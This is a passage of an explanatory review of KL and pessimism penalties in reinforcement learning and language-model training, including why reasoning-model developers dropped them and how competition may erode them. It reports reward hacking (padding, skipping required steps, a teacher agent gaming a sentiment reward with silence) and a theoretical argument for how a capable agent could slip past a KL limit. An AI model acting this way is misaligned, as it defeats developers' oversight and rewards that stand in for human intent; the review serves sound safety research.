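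| CQL | Full CQL penalty | 41.3% | 38.5 | 61.7% |

Keeping the full CQL penalty did not prevent the early drop in performance, and CQL had the lowest final success rate of the four methods. On one kitchen task, its success rate fell from 70% to zero and finished at 44%. WSRL lost 68 points on the same task but recovered to 93%, while ANCHOR lost 6 points and reached 100%.

ANCHOR's lead may be partly due to tuning. Cho and colleagues chose its settings separately for each task from 18 combinations, while the competing methods mostly used settings from the WSRL code. ANCHOR still reduced the early drop when they moderately changed the anchor's settings on the three tasks they checked, so this benefit does not depend on one specific combination.

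Both the anchor and its removal mattered. In a further comparison, success collapsed early on all three tasks without an anchor. With a permanent anchor, the early phase was stable, but the agents could end up with lower success, especially if the offline policy was weak. A bound in the paper explains this effect. If the offline policy falls short of the best one by Δ, holding the agent near it for T₁ rounds can reduce total performance by up to T₁ · Δ, plus a term for how far the policy drifts during that time. The T₁ · Δ term is ten times as large for a 50-point shortfall as for a 5-point one.

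An anchor also can't make an agent explore. In a larger maze, ANCHOR performed worse at the end of fine-tuning than at the start. Keeping the full CQL penalty and a fixed anchor raised average success during much of fine-tuning but made no significant difference by the end.

### What to stay close to

*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple rule for what an agent should preserve during fine-tuning. If the pretrained policy earns more than the average return in the recorded data, the agent should stay close to that policy. If it earns less, the agent should keep training on the data. If the two are about equal, either approach will do.

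The test covered 21 datasets with three pretraining methods each, for 63 settings in all. The rule was right in 45 settings and predicted the opposite of the result in only 3. A fixed prediction that staying close to the policy works best would have been right in 27. When the policy and the records were about equal, the rule was right in only 2 of 8 settings, although most of the differences there were small.

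In 32 of the settings, the trained policy was better than the records. To stay close to that policy, Li and colleagues either kept the pretraining penalty at full strength or used a warmup and then no penalty. The warmup did better in 27 settings. Keeping the penalty did better in the other 5, where the policy was already close to the best possible and had little to gain from exploring.

A penalty can also stop tying the agent to the offline data even if no one removes it. Many offline methods include a term that rewards imitating recorded actions. If the old records are gone, that term makes the agent imitate its own recent behaviour. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found in *Freeze, Don't Clone* that this quickly erased what the agent had learned offline. Varying the weight on imitation from a tenth of the default to ten times the default did not prevent the collapse.

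Freezing the network that models the recorded behaviour worked. In IFQL, one of their three methods, this network proposes several actions and the Q-network, which keeps learning, picks the best. Across 35 tasks, freezing did substantially better than continued imitation. On a task with two cubes, IFQL reached 85% success when the researchers froze the behaviour network at once, 71% when they froze it after 200,000 steps, and 40% when they never froze it.

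IFQL's agent is still restricted to actions that the frozen network proposes. If the network makes 32 proposals per decision, an action with a one-in-a-thousand chance on each will be available in about 3% of decisions, however high its Q-value. The agents improved anyway, probably because the proposals were varied enough to include good actions. Performance collapsed when Islam and colleagues replaced the network with a simpler one that could represent only a single typical action per situation, plus some noise. They expect a frozen network to need updating if the environment changes a lot.

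The best amount of pessimism can change when the environment does. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several policies trained on the same data, some to maximize predicted reward and others to avoid situations where the model of the environment was uncertain. The most pessimistic policy did best on the original task, but the most optimistic one did best after the researchers changed the physics and the rewards. A developer who doesn't know what the online task will be like therefore can't choose the right penalty weight in advance.

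The proposed method, HiP3, keeps a pool of policies and learns online which one to use in each situation. It averaged 77.3 on the altered tasks and 88.6 on the original ones, while Cal-QL averaged 44.3 and 65.7. Pessimism still had an advantage with good data. On the original two-legged walker task, with data that included some expert records, Cal-QL scored 109.6 and HiP3 scored 79.3. HiP3 also runs its policies on the new task to pick the candidates, and its performance still dips when fine-tuning begins.

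### A claim that pessimism backfires

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that more conservative offline training leads to more reward hacking once a language model starts learning online. If so, developers who train a model conservatively to make later fine-tuning safer would instead make it more dangerous.

The researchers trained three versions of Qwen3-14B, an open language model, on pairs of better and worse answers using direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO has a weight, β, that controls how closely the new model stays to the original, and the three versions used values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. Each version then trained online on grade-school maths questions, with the average score from three smaller reward models as its reward. The researchers separately tracked how many answers were correct.

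They measure hacking as the reward-model score minus the accuracy, each divided by its size at the first step. The positive gaps, summed over the run, total 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

With only three settings of β, the totals would come out in increasing order one time in six even if β had no effect, yet the paper reports a p-value below 0.05. It also fits a three-parameter curve to these three points and uses it to derive a recommended maximum β of 1.082. As Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge, such a curve can pass through the points exactly even if it doesn't describe the real relationship.

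The experiment also can't show which stage of training caused the difference, because β affected both. During the online phase, a penalty with strength proportional to the same β held each version near its own starting point. Other things being equal, this penalty was nearly eight times as strong for the most conservative version as for the least. A stronger online penalty should normally reduce hacking, so the online penalty doesn't explain the result away.

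The measure of hacking is a bigger problem. The gap was negative most of the time, which means accuracy had grown more than the reward-model score relative to the first step. In the least conservative version it reached about −3 million, probably because the formula divided by a number close to zero. The formula adds about 0.0000001 to the first-step figure to avoid dividing by exactly zero, so if the first batch contained no correct answers, a later accuracy of 36% would produce a gap of roughly that size. If so, the extreme value reflects a large real improvement, which the total ignores because it counts only positive gaps.

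The proposed explanation also has little support. Its first step is that conservative training makes a model's answers less varied, which the researchers measure as lower entropy. But the three versions had almost the same entropy, 0.81 to 0.82, and the most conservative version's entropy rose slightly during online training.

The paper's theory even suggests the opposite. Its proposition states that entropy never rises as β increases, but the derivative in its appendix implies that entropy never falls. Neither is true in general. In the earlier example, where the reference policy takes the novel action 5% of the time, lowering β from 1 to 0.05 raises that share from 6% to 51%, which makes behaviour more varied, but lowering β further to 0.01 raises it to nearly 100%, which makes behaviour less varied.

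Conservative training may still backfire in some cases, but this experiment gives little reason to think so. A better test would fine-tune all three versions with the same online penalty, repeat each run several times, and report accuracy and reward-model scores separately.

### Harm that a success rate doesn't count

Most of these experiments measure success or return. In a simulated kitchen, a robot that knocks over the kettle and one that stands still can both score zero. A drop in success is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the agent's behaviour has become, and the agent may still be unsafe when its success rises.

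Cho and colleagues measured how far some of their agents strayed from the data. They counted a state as highly novel if it was more unusual than about 95% of recorded states. In the first 30,000 steps on one kitchen task, 44% of the states that ANCHOR visited were highly novel, compared with 77% for an agent that used a fading imitation term instead. On the door task, the figure was about 95% for both. The Golden Handcuffs agent relies on novelty as a warning sign, and even an anchored agent encountered many highly novel states, though these were not necessarily harmful. The ANCHOR experiments did not include hard safety constraints.

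Research on safe reinforcement learning counts constraint violations, usually as a "cost" separate from the reward. *FOSP* (2024) reports both the average cost over the whole of training and the cost of the resulting policy. On camera-based tasks, an agent trained offline for safety reduced its costs further during online fine-tuning. An algorithm that learned only online performed the tasks better but violated more constraints. This suggests that caution learned offline can persist during fine-tuning and that it reduces task performance, although the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

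Online experience can also make an agent safer if it includes information about costs. In *SaFormer* (2023), an agent had to keep its costs below limits stricter than any it had seen in training. It rarely did so after offline training alone, but it met the limits after online fine-tuning. However, *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) points out that most actions in safe offline datasets have no cost. An agent trained on such data has seen few examples of what to avoid, and may have to violate the limits to learn where they are.

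*Failure-Aware RL* (2026) tries to avoid those violations in robots that handle objects. Offline, it trains a policy for the task, a separate policy for recovering from trouble, and a model that predicts the next several steps. The task policy can then improve online while the model predicts likely failures and the recovery policy responds to them. Developers could use a design like this to drop general pessimism but stay cautious about particular dangers.

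But someone has to specify those dangers first. Online learning corrects wrong estimates of the reward, but not a reward that leaves out a harm. In the database example, the agent would earn more in every trial by using the old maintenance script than by asking for permission. As its KL penalty faded, it would come to use the script nearly every time, and a benchmark would record this as successful fine-tuning.

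## The KL penalty in language-model training and its removal

ChatGPT is the best-known system trained with a KL penalty. In training on human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The reference policy is the language model before this last stage. Each action is a token, which is a word or part of one, and the penalty lowers the reward when the model chooses tokens that the earlier model would rarely have chosen. In 2025, several groups that trained models to solve maths problems dropped the penalty, and their results give some idea of how much it limits performance and what it prevents.

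### What the penalty protects against

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reasons for the KL penalty. Without it, a model can exploit errors in the reward model, produce degenerate text, or give nearly the same answer every time.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the classic study of the first problem in 2022. They built a "real" reward function and a simpler proxy that agreed closely with it on the original model's answers. They then trained models on the proxy and used KL divergence to measure how far the models moved from the original. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) report in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the real reward rose and then fell with this distance, roughly following an upside-down parabola. A KL penalty of the right strength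 stops the model near the top of that curve.

The penalty resembles value pessimism because a reward model tends to be least reliable on answers unlike those that people compared. But the penalty grows with distance from the reference policy, whether or not the reward is uncertain. KL divergence computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and a model that always gives one kind of answer has a divergence of ln(1/p) nats, where p is the probability of that kind of answer under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy responds to a hard question by saying it doesn't know 1% of the time. Training the model to say this every time produces a divergence of 4.6 nats, even if people have rated thousands of such responses and the reward model predicts their ratings perfectly. If the reference policy flatters the user 90% of the time and the reward model wrongly gives flattery higher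 scores, always flattering produces a divergence of only 0.1 nats.

### Moving the pessimism into the reward model

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* tests whether pessimism about the reward can replace the KL penalty. The method, called PET, fine-tunes an ordinary reward model. In each round, a language model writes many candidate answers to a prompt (between 16 and 128 in the tests), and PET selects the one with the highest reward. It then adjusts the reward model to make this sum small:

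(average reward of the selected answers − average reward of the reference policy's answers) + β · error in predicting human choices

The part in brackets lowers the reward of whichever answers currently score highest, much as CQL pushes down the highest Q-values. The last part keeps the reward model consistent with the human comparisons. A larger β therefore means less pessimism here.

The guarantee depends on coverage, as it does for other pessimistic methods. If the human comparisons cover the answers that another reward model would select, selecting answers with the pessimistic reward model does about as well as using that model.

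The researchers tested PET by training a small model, with a billion parameters, to summarize texts. A larger model judged how often its summaries beat ones written by people:

| Reward model | Wins with KL penalty | KL divergence | Wins without KL penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Removing the KL penalty ruined the summaries when the reward model was ordinary but raised the win rate by almost five points when it was pessimistic, so combining the pessimistic model with the penalty was too cautious. However, the pessimistic model without the penalty beat the ordinary model with it by only 0.6 points, which is too little to show an improvement. PET did better on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, scoring 98.3 against 91.8 for the standard method.

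The PET model ended up about twelve times as far from the reference policy as the standard model and still wrote good summaries. A limit on distance would have excluded it. Distance matters more for safety, however, because PET is pessimistic about what human raters would prefer and so offers little protection against harms they would overlook. A tight KL limit makes it harder to reach any behaviour that the original model rarely showed, including behaviour whose harm nobody would notice.

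### Why reasoning models dropped it

For many maths problems, a program can compare the final answer with the correct one, so training doesn't need a reward model. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and several universities, describes a training system of this kind. The system builds on GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several answers to each question and makes the model more likely to give those that score above the group's average. It omits the KL penalty that standard GRPO includes.

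DAPO argues that a model learning to reason at length "can diverge significantly from the initial model", so the KL restriction "is not necessary". This argument is incomplete, because moving far from the initial model might also do harm. The choice of reward, which the paper presents separately, partly addresses that concern. Because learned reward models are prone to reward hacking, DAPO instead gives the model 1 for a correct answer and −1 for any other. A correct answer earns the same reward however unlikely the initial model was to give it.

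The finished system scored 50% on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. The team attributes all 20 points to five other changes, and none of the reported steps isolates the effect of removing the KL penalty, so the gain doesn't show whether removing it helped.

One of the five changes loosened a different restraint, GRPO's clipping of updates. GRPO stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once it has grown by 20% in one round, so a token with a probability of 1% can get to about 1.2%. The ByteDance team raised the upper limit to 28% so that rare tokens could become common sooner. At the maximum rate, a token would need 22 rounds to go from 1% to over 50% under the old limit and 16 under the new one. Clipping limits how fast the model moves away from the reference policy, but without a KL penalty the objective does not penalize how far it moves.

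A small experiment on addition shows how the penalty can hold back learning. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, taught a version of GPT-2 to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step, then used reinforcement learning to train it further on eight-digit numbers. Most of the steps were familiar, but the result depended on a few critical tokens where the model tended to treat the number as if it were shorter. With the standard KL penalty, the probability of getting these tokens right often fell back to its starting value.

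Vassoyan and colleagues fixed this by weakening the penalty wherever the original model was unsure what to write. They multiplied the penalty at each token by the original model's certainty, a number between 0 and 1, raised to a chosen power. With a power of 10, a certainty of 0.7 reduces the penalty to about 3% of its full value. The modified penalty gave much better results than the standard one.

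Value pessimism would do the reverse and increase the penalty where the agent is more uncertain. The modified penalty works here because the original model is uncertain only about the next step, while a program can check with certainty whether the final sum is right. If the reward were also unreliable, the same change could remove the penalty where it was most needed.

### Results with and without the penalty

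Three papers compared GRPO with and without the KL penalty on tasks whose answers a program could check. *APO* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on problems that include images. *Self-Aligned Reward* (Han, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) trained a smaller language model on maths. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer questions about distances, sizes and directions in videos.

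| Task | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Visual maths (MathVista) | 60.5 | 64.1 |
| Visual maths (MathVerse) | 37.5 | 38.9 |
| Text maths, reward for correctness only | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Text maths, with an added reward for relevance | 54.1 | 53.3 |
| Spatial questions about videos | Stable training | Training easily collapsed |

The 3.6-point gain on MathVista appears to be the difference between the best scores from each run. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and was ahead for most of training, but its score later declined while the penalized model's kept rising. The unpenalized model also did worse on general tests of image understanding. Hong and colleagues attribute both problems to forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities as training changes the model. A developer could avoid the decline in maths by stopping training at the peak, but might not notice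 the loss of general ability if they looked only at maths scores.

A later version made the penalty depend on how hard each question was. The model answers every question eight times. Correct answers to hard questions get a reduced penalty, and all other answers get the full penalty. If only one of the eight attempts succeeds, the correct answer receives 29% of the usual penalty, and if seven succeed, each correct answer receives 91%. The MathVista score rose to 66.1, higher than with the full penalty or with none. The full method, which also discourages long wrong answers, beat the original model on general tests too. This version fits pessimism better, because it relaxes the penalty on an unusual answer only after a program has confirmed that the answer is right.

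In the text-maths experiments, removing the penalty changed the average score by less than a point. The average rose slightly when correctness was the only reward, and fell slightly when the model was also rewarded for answers that, by its own assessment, depended closely on the question. This would fit the idea that the penalty matters more when part of the reward is hard to check. But the differences are tiny and come from one small model, and Han and colleagues interpret them as a trade-off between accuracy and shorter answers.

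The penalty was also very weak. Its weight was 0.001, so the penalty for an answer 100 nats from the reference policy would be 0.1, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The comparison is only rough, because the training method adjusts rewards within each group. Removing the penalty would probably make little difference to the final policy.

For the video questions, however, Liao and colleagues prevented collapse with an even smaller penalty, weighted at 0.0001. They suspect that something about their task made the penalty necessary. Another possible explanation is that GRPO learns only from differences within a group of answers. If every answer to a question scores zero, the reward provides no learning signal, and even a tiny penalty can move the model back towards coherent language.

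The same experiments showed that rule-based rewards don't eliminate reward hacking. The researchers wanted the model to describe what it saw before answering, but it sometimes left the description out and still met the format rule. When they added a reward for length, the model padded some answers with extra formatting marks instead of adding useful content. The training included the KL penalty, but it was apparently too weak to prevent the reward hacking.

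### Weak penalties and strong ones

A KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 may preserve performance because it barely restrains the model. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examines how well a trained model can share its work with a junior model, a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. A KL penalty towards the junior should help by keeping the two alike. At a weight of 0.001, the trained model kept its ability to solve problems alone, but handoffs between the two went no better than with ordinary GRPO. At 0.1, the trained model's text was the most predictable to the junior, but its solo score fell by more than five points and handoffs had the lowest accuracy of all.

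*ARMOR* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in long training runs where the model has begun to overoptimize its reward. It used the best model so far as the reference policy. A KL penalty weight of 1.0 kept training stable only by holding the model so close to the reference that it couldn't explore enough to improve.

A moderate penalty can also fail to prevent a serious loss of variety. The usual form of KL divergence rises sharply when a model often gives answers that the reference policy rarely gives, but rises little when the model stops giving answers that the reference policy often gives. Suppose the reference policy uses ten good ways of solving a problem equally often. A model that uses only one of them has a divergence of just ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. If that one is a shortcut that works on the training problems but fails elsewhere, the penalty does little to keep the model from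 relying on it.

Some KL penalties limit how much a model can change while reusing a batch of data, without tying it to a trusted starting point. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) tested one that measured distance from the policy that had just produced the training examples. Removing it made GRPO collapse when the only reward came at the end of a task, with errors increasing as training went on. This is evidence that the penalty stabilizes training, but not that it preserves the caution of an earlier model.

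Staying close to the reference policy is not always safer. In the safety-training experiments of *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models that had moved further from the reference model, up to a threshold, scored higher on safety after later fine-tuning for another purpose. This makes sense, since safety training is supposed to change the model, and a strong penalty would preserve the behavior that the developers wanted to remove.

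Newer methods are designed to preserve particular abilities without restricting everything else. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies its penalty to correct answers from the reference model, so the penalty doesn't preserve old mistakes while the model learns a new task. A small model trained without this part of the penalty lost much of its mathematical reasoning. Using more reference answers in each update improved retention and had little effect on learning the new task. Developers can use this approach to protect abilities that are easy to test, but avoiding unforeseen harm is not an ability with a set of correct answers.

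### What developers disclose

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues described all the leading language models as trained with a KL penalty. That soon stopped being true of models whose developers publish their methods. Mistral dropped the penalty for its Magistral reasoning model in 2025, explaining that the model moved far from its starting point anyway and that running a second copy for comparison wasn't worth the compute. The Allen Institute for AI also trained Olmo 3 without it. DeepSeek kept a KL penalty for V3.2 but varied its strength by subject, and reported that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi k1.5 describes a penalty for moving away from the model at the start of each training round, so the total distance can keep growing.

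Others have changed the penalty during training. Hong and colleagues describe MM-Eureka, which trained general reasoning without a KL penalty and then added one in a second stage for particular subjects. Another project, OThink-MR1, gradually strengthened the penalty. Both increased the penalty over time, while ANCHOR's fades. An early penalty can prevent a collapse at the start, and a late one can limit forgetting once the model has explored, so the order may depend on which problem a developer most wants to avoid.

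Much less is public about the leading closed models. *DAPO* (2025) says that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 reasoning model conceals key technical details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the KL settings of their current flagship models, so outsiders can't tell whether these companies use a penalty or how strong it is. Evidence that open developers have dropped the penalty doesn't show that these companies have done the same. Even a published penalty weight would be hard to interpret without knowing the reward scale, the reference policy and how often that policy changes.

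### Why a KL limit may not restrain a capable agent

Cohen and colleagues argue that even if a developer keeps the penalty specifically for safety, it may fail to restrain a much more capable agent. They consider an agent that has an imperfect reward and must stay close to an imitator, a model trained to predict what trusted people would do. A pretrained language model is roughly such an imitator. The penalty limits how far the agent departs from the imitator, but the agent could still depart much further from what the people would do.

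For example, the people might never delete a company's backups, while the imitator is uncertain and gives deletion a probability of 1%. An agent that deletes the backups 1% of the time has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the people it imitates behave, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a twin. Like the doomed model in the safety theorem for the pessimistic agent of 2020, the twin makes the same predictions as the original until some unprecedented event, so no data from before the event can tell them apart. After the event, the twin predicts actions that earn close to the maximum reward.

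If the twin's program is Δ bits longer than the original's, the twin has at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight, and this ratio stays the same until the event. When the event happens, the agent can start acting as the twins predict, which adds at most Δ bits of KL divergence in total, or about 0.69Δ nats. With Δ = 30, a KL limit of 21 nats would let the agent get near-maximal reward for the rest of its life, however safely the people had behaved.

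The doomed model made the 2020 agent more cautious, but the twins have the opposite effect. The imitator can't rule out that the people would do something they would in fact never do, so the agent can do it with only a small KL penalty.

More training data helps surprisingly little. As more events occur, the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred becomes more complex, which raises Δ and so increases the KL penalty for misbehaviour. But this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions even after training on enormous datasets.

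The theorem doesn't show that ordinary language models behave this way. No one can build the ideal imitator, and a real one might assign such twins much lower probability. The danger also depends on whether the agent can find a near-optimal policy and whether getting near-maximal reward requires something harmful, such as taking control of the reward itself.

### Spending 10 or 20 nats

To test parts of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student. Another program rated how positive the student's replies were, and higher ratings gave the agent more reward. Mixtral was also the reference policy, so the penalty was supposed to keep the teacher's messages similar to what Mixtral would have written.

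They first tried the usual fixed penalty for each token, but had trouble setting its weight. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer mattered, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. Sharp thresholds like those in the earlier KL examples could cause this. The researchers therefore designed a network that could not exceed a KL budget for the whole conversation, and gradually raised the budget during training.

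With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which reliably earned a reward of 0.5. The teacher used most of the KL budget in the first few turns, because after several silent turns Mixtral gave further silence a high probability. The teacher also used some of the budget to switch from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into the conversation. With 10 nats it couldn't guarantee silence, but it still used almost the whole budget to make silence more likely.

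A KL budget of 10 nats can make an outcome certain if the reference policy gives it a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral, as the theory predicts. In comparisons of paired transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the original model over the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time.

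In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent gave empty replies about as often, and the 20-nat agent gave them more often. A developer who tracked only the average divergence per token would have seen it fall. Over the 256 tokens of a standard conversation, 20 nats averages just 0.08 per token, but the agent can use all 20 on a few tokens that change the rest of the conversation.

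The harm here is limited to bad teaching, and Cohen and colleagues say that both models were too weak to test the full theory. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple, unusual behaviour with little KL divergence. It doesn't confirm that strategies with near-maximal reward are generally simple, since silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded. The experiment also had only seven training runs, and the researchers excluded one 10-nat run because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

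### A more pessimistic imitator

They propose keeping the KL limit but replacing the reference policy with an imitator based on a method that Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda published in 2022. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any credible model of the people it imitates gives it. It selects the credible models with the same kind of test as the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues studied.

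Suppose two credible models predict that the people would ask permission 90% of the time and delete the backups 10% of the time, while a third predicts that they would always ask permission. The pessimistic imitator asks permission with probability 90%, deletes the backups with probability zero, and asks a person for help with the remaining 10%. Any agent that might delete the backups therefore has an infinite KL divergence from the imitator, so any finite limit on the divergence rules that agent out.

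If the credible models include the true one, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people would. An agent within b nats of the imitator is therefore also within b nats of the people, which the ordinary KL limit does not guarantee. As with the guardrail, being 99% sure that the true model always stays credible requires a very low threshold, so the imitator must count a great many unlikely models as credible.

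The drawback is that when the credible models disagree completely, the imitator may give every action zero probability, and the agent then has to stop and ask for help. The sum of the cubes of the help probabilities over all time is finite, so requests eventually become rare, but the total number can still be large. For example, a help probability of 1/√t at step t satisfies this condition but leads to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

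Nobody has found a practical way to build this imitator for a modern language model. Several separately trained models could substitute for the full set of credible ones, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same possibility. They also concede that preventing radically inhuman behaviour could limit superhuman intelligence. They hope for "decently-superhuman" performance, but offer no way to achieve the best possible performance.

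That limit would conflict with the reason for dropping the KL penalty in reasoning training. To discover a new way to solve a problem, a model has to write something its demonstrators might never have written. An ordinary imitator usually assigns such a solution a small probability, which training can increase. The pessimistic imitator may assign it zero probability, even if a program could confirm within seconds that it is correct.

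## Whether competition and commerce would erode pessimism in frontier systems

A model restrained by the pessimistic imitator would stop to ask for help, and it would have to compete with models that carry on without asking. Competition could lead developers never to adopt pessimism, to weaken it after adopting it, or to remove it altogether. Showing that a company weakened or removed a penalty requires knowing that it had one. If it never had one, the reason may have nothing to do with competition.

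### Whether frontier systems contain any value pessimism

No frontier developer appears to have announced that it trains a flagship model with value pessimism. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company trained the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI fine-tuned a pretrained model on good answers, then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The description does not mention any deduction for uncertainty.

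The companies' safety policies don't mention one either. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five kinds of claim that could support a case that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm:

- it can't carry out the task alone
- it applies human values even in novel settings
- it follows instructions that rule out the harm
- people and other AI systems oversee it effectively
- it lacks the access it would need

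The second claim relies on the model to act well in unfamiliar settings, whereas a pessimistic agent would avoid them or hand control to a mentor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests a similar mix for models in high-stakes settings, including restricted access, monitoring, and evidence that the models don't tend to deceive people.

None of these documents is a complete recipe, so their omissions are weak evidence. Still, unless companies are using penalties they haven't disclosed, the first outcome is what happened, and competition isn't needed to explain it. Nobody has a practical version of the agents that come with safety proofs. The developers who dropped the KL penalty from reasoning training gave mainly technical reasons, and that penalty isn't value pessimism anyway. The claim that competition would erode value pessimism is therefore mostly a prediction, based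 on companies' incentives and how they have treated other safeguards.

### A firm's choice of penalty weight

Suppose a firm chooses its penalty weight λ to make this total as small as possible:

c·λ + s·H·p·exp(−λ)

The first part is the performance the firm loses through caution, which is c for each unit of λ. In the second part, H is the harm an accident would do and p is the probability of an accident without any caution. Each unit of λ divides that probability by about 2.7. The firm bears only a share s of the harm, through lost customers, repairs and lawsuits, and other people bear the rest.

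The firm should raise λ until a little more caution costs as much as it saves. This happens at λ = ln(s·H·p/c), or at zero if s·H·p is no larger than c. With H = 1,000 and p = 0.1, the results are:

| Share of harm the firm bears (s) | Cost of caution (c) | Best λ for the firm | Remaining risk | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.3 | 1% | 33 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.7 | 5% | 57 |
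| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 100 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0 | 10% | 100 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.4 | 2.5% | 32 |

A firm that bears a tenth of the harm uses no penalty, even though a λ of 2.3 would cut the total cost by two thirds. Competition acts mainly by raising c, because a small drop in performance loses more sales when customers can easily switch to a slightly better model. If competition doubles c for the firm that bears a fifth of the harm, its best λ falls from 0.7 to zero, although the danger hasn't changed.

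The firm also has to rely on its own estimate of p, and overly optimistic staff can lower λ as much as weak liability does. If the true risk is 10%, a firm that bears all the harm but believes the risk is 1% will choose a λ of zero, as will a firm that estimates the risk correctly but expects to bear a tenth of the harm.

The model overstates the tradeoff by assuming that every unit of caution lowers performance, when a moderate penalty often improves scores. If raising λ from 0 to 0.5 does not lower performance, the firm has no reason to go below 0.5, however little of the harm it bears. Competition would then erode only the caution beyond what helps scores, but that is the caution a designer would add to guard against unforeseen harms.

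It may be too optimistic in another respect, because it makes risk rise smoothly as λ falls. In practice, the risk from a rare action can jump, as in the earlier KL examples, so a firm that trims its penalty a little each year could lose most of its protection against such an action in a single year.

### Racing against other developers

How much a team loses by being cautious also depends on what its rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

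Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth the safety level times e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

safety level = μ / (e·n)

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the probability of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams disliked each other half as much, they would choose full safety.

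Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the probability of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if every team knows both. When every team knows both, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, so closer races are more dangerous. Frontier AI looks like a close race. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

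The race model by Armstrong and colleagues has a single winner and a single chance of disaster, whereas AI companies sell new systems year after year and lose business when one misbehaves. Its finding that information can increase the danger concerns information about capabilities, which public leaderboards provide. Openness about safeguards might reduce the danger, because companies could then agree to keep them and check that the others had. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that such agreements could move teams away from the dangerous equilibrium.

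Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the problem a prisoner's dilemma, the standard name for it. Suppose two firms evenly split a market worth 100, and both use a pessimism penalty. If only one drops the penalty, its better scores win it 70 and leave the other 30. Each dropped penalty also costs both firms 15, because an accident at either would hurt the whole industry. Each firm gets 50 if both keep the penalty and 20 if both drop it. If only one drops it, that firm gets 55 and the other gets 15. Dropping the penalty therefore gains a firm 5 whatever the other does, so both drop it and get 20 each instead of 50.

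Neither firm can solve this alone, which may be why many people in the industry want governments involved. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that became necessary.

### Why a penalty is easy to relax

Relaxing a pessimism penalty is easier than shutting down a monitoring system, which requires a company to reassign staff and switch off software that other teams use. An engineer can relax the penalty by changing one number before a training run. The change needs no announcement, and the engineer may consider it routine tuning.

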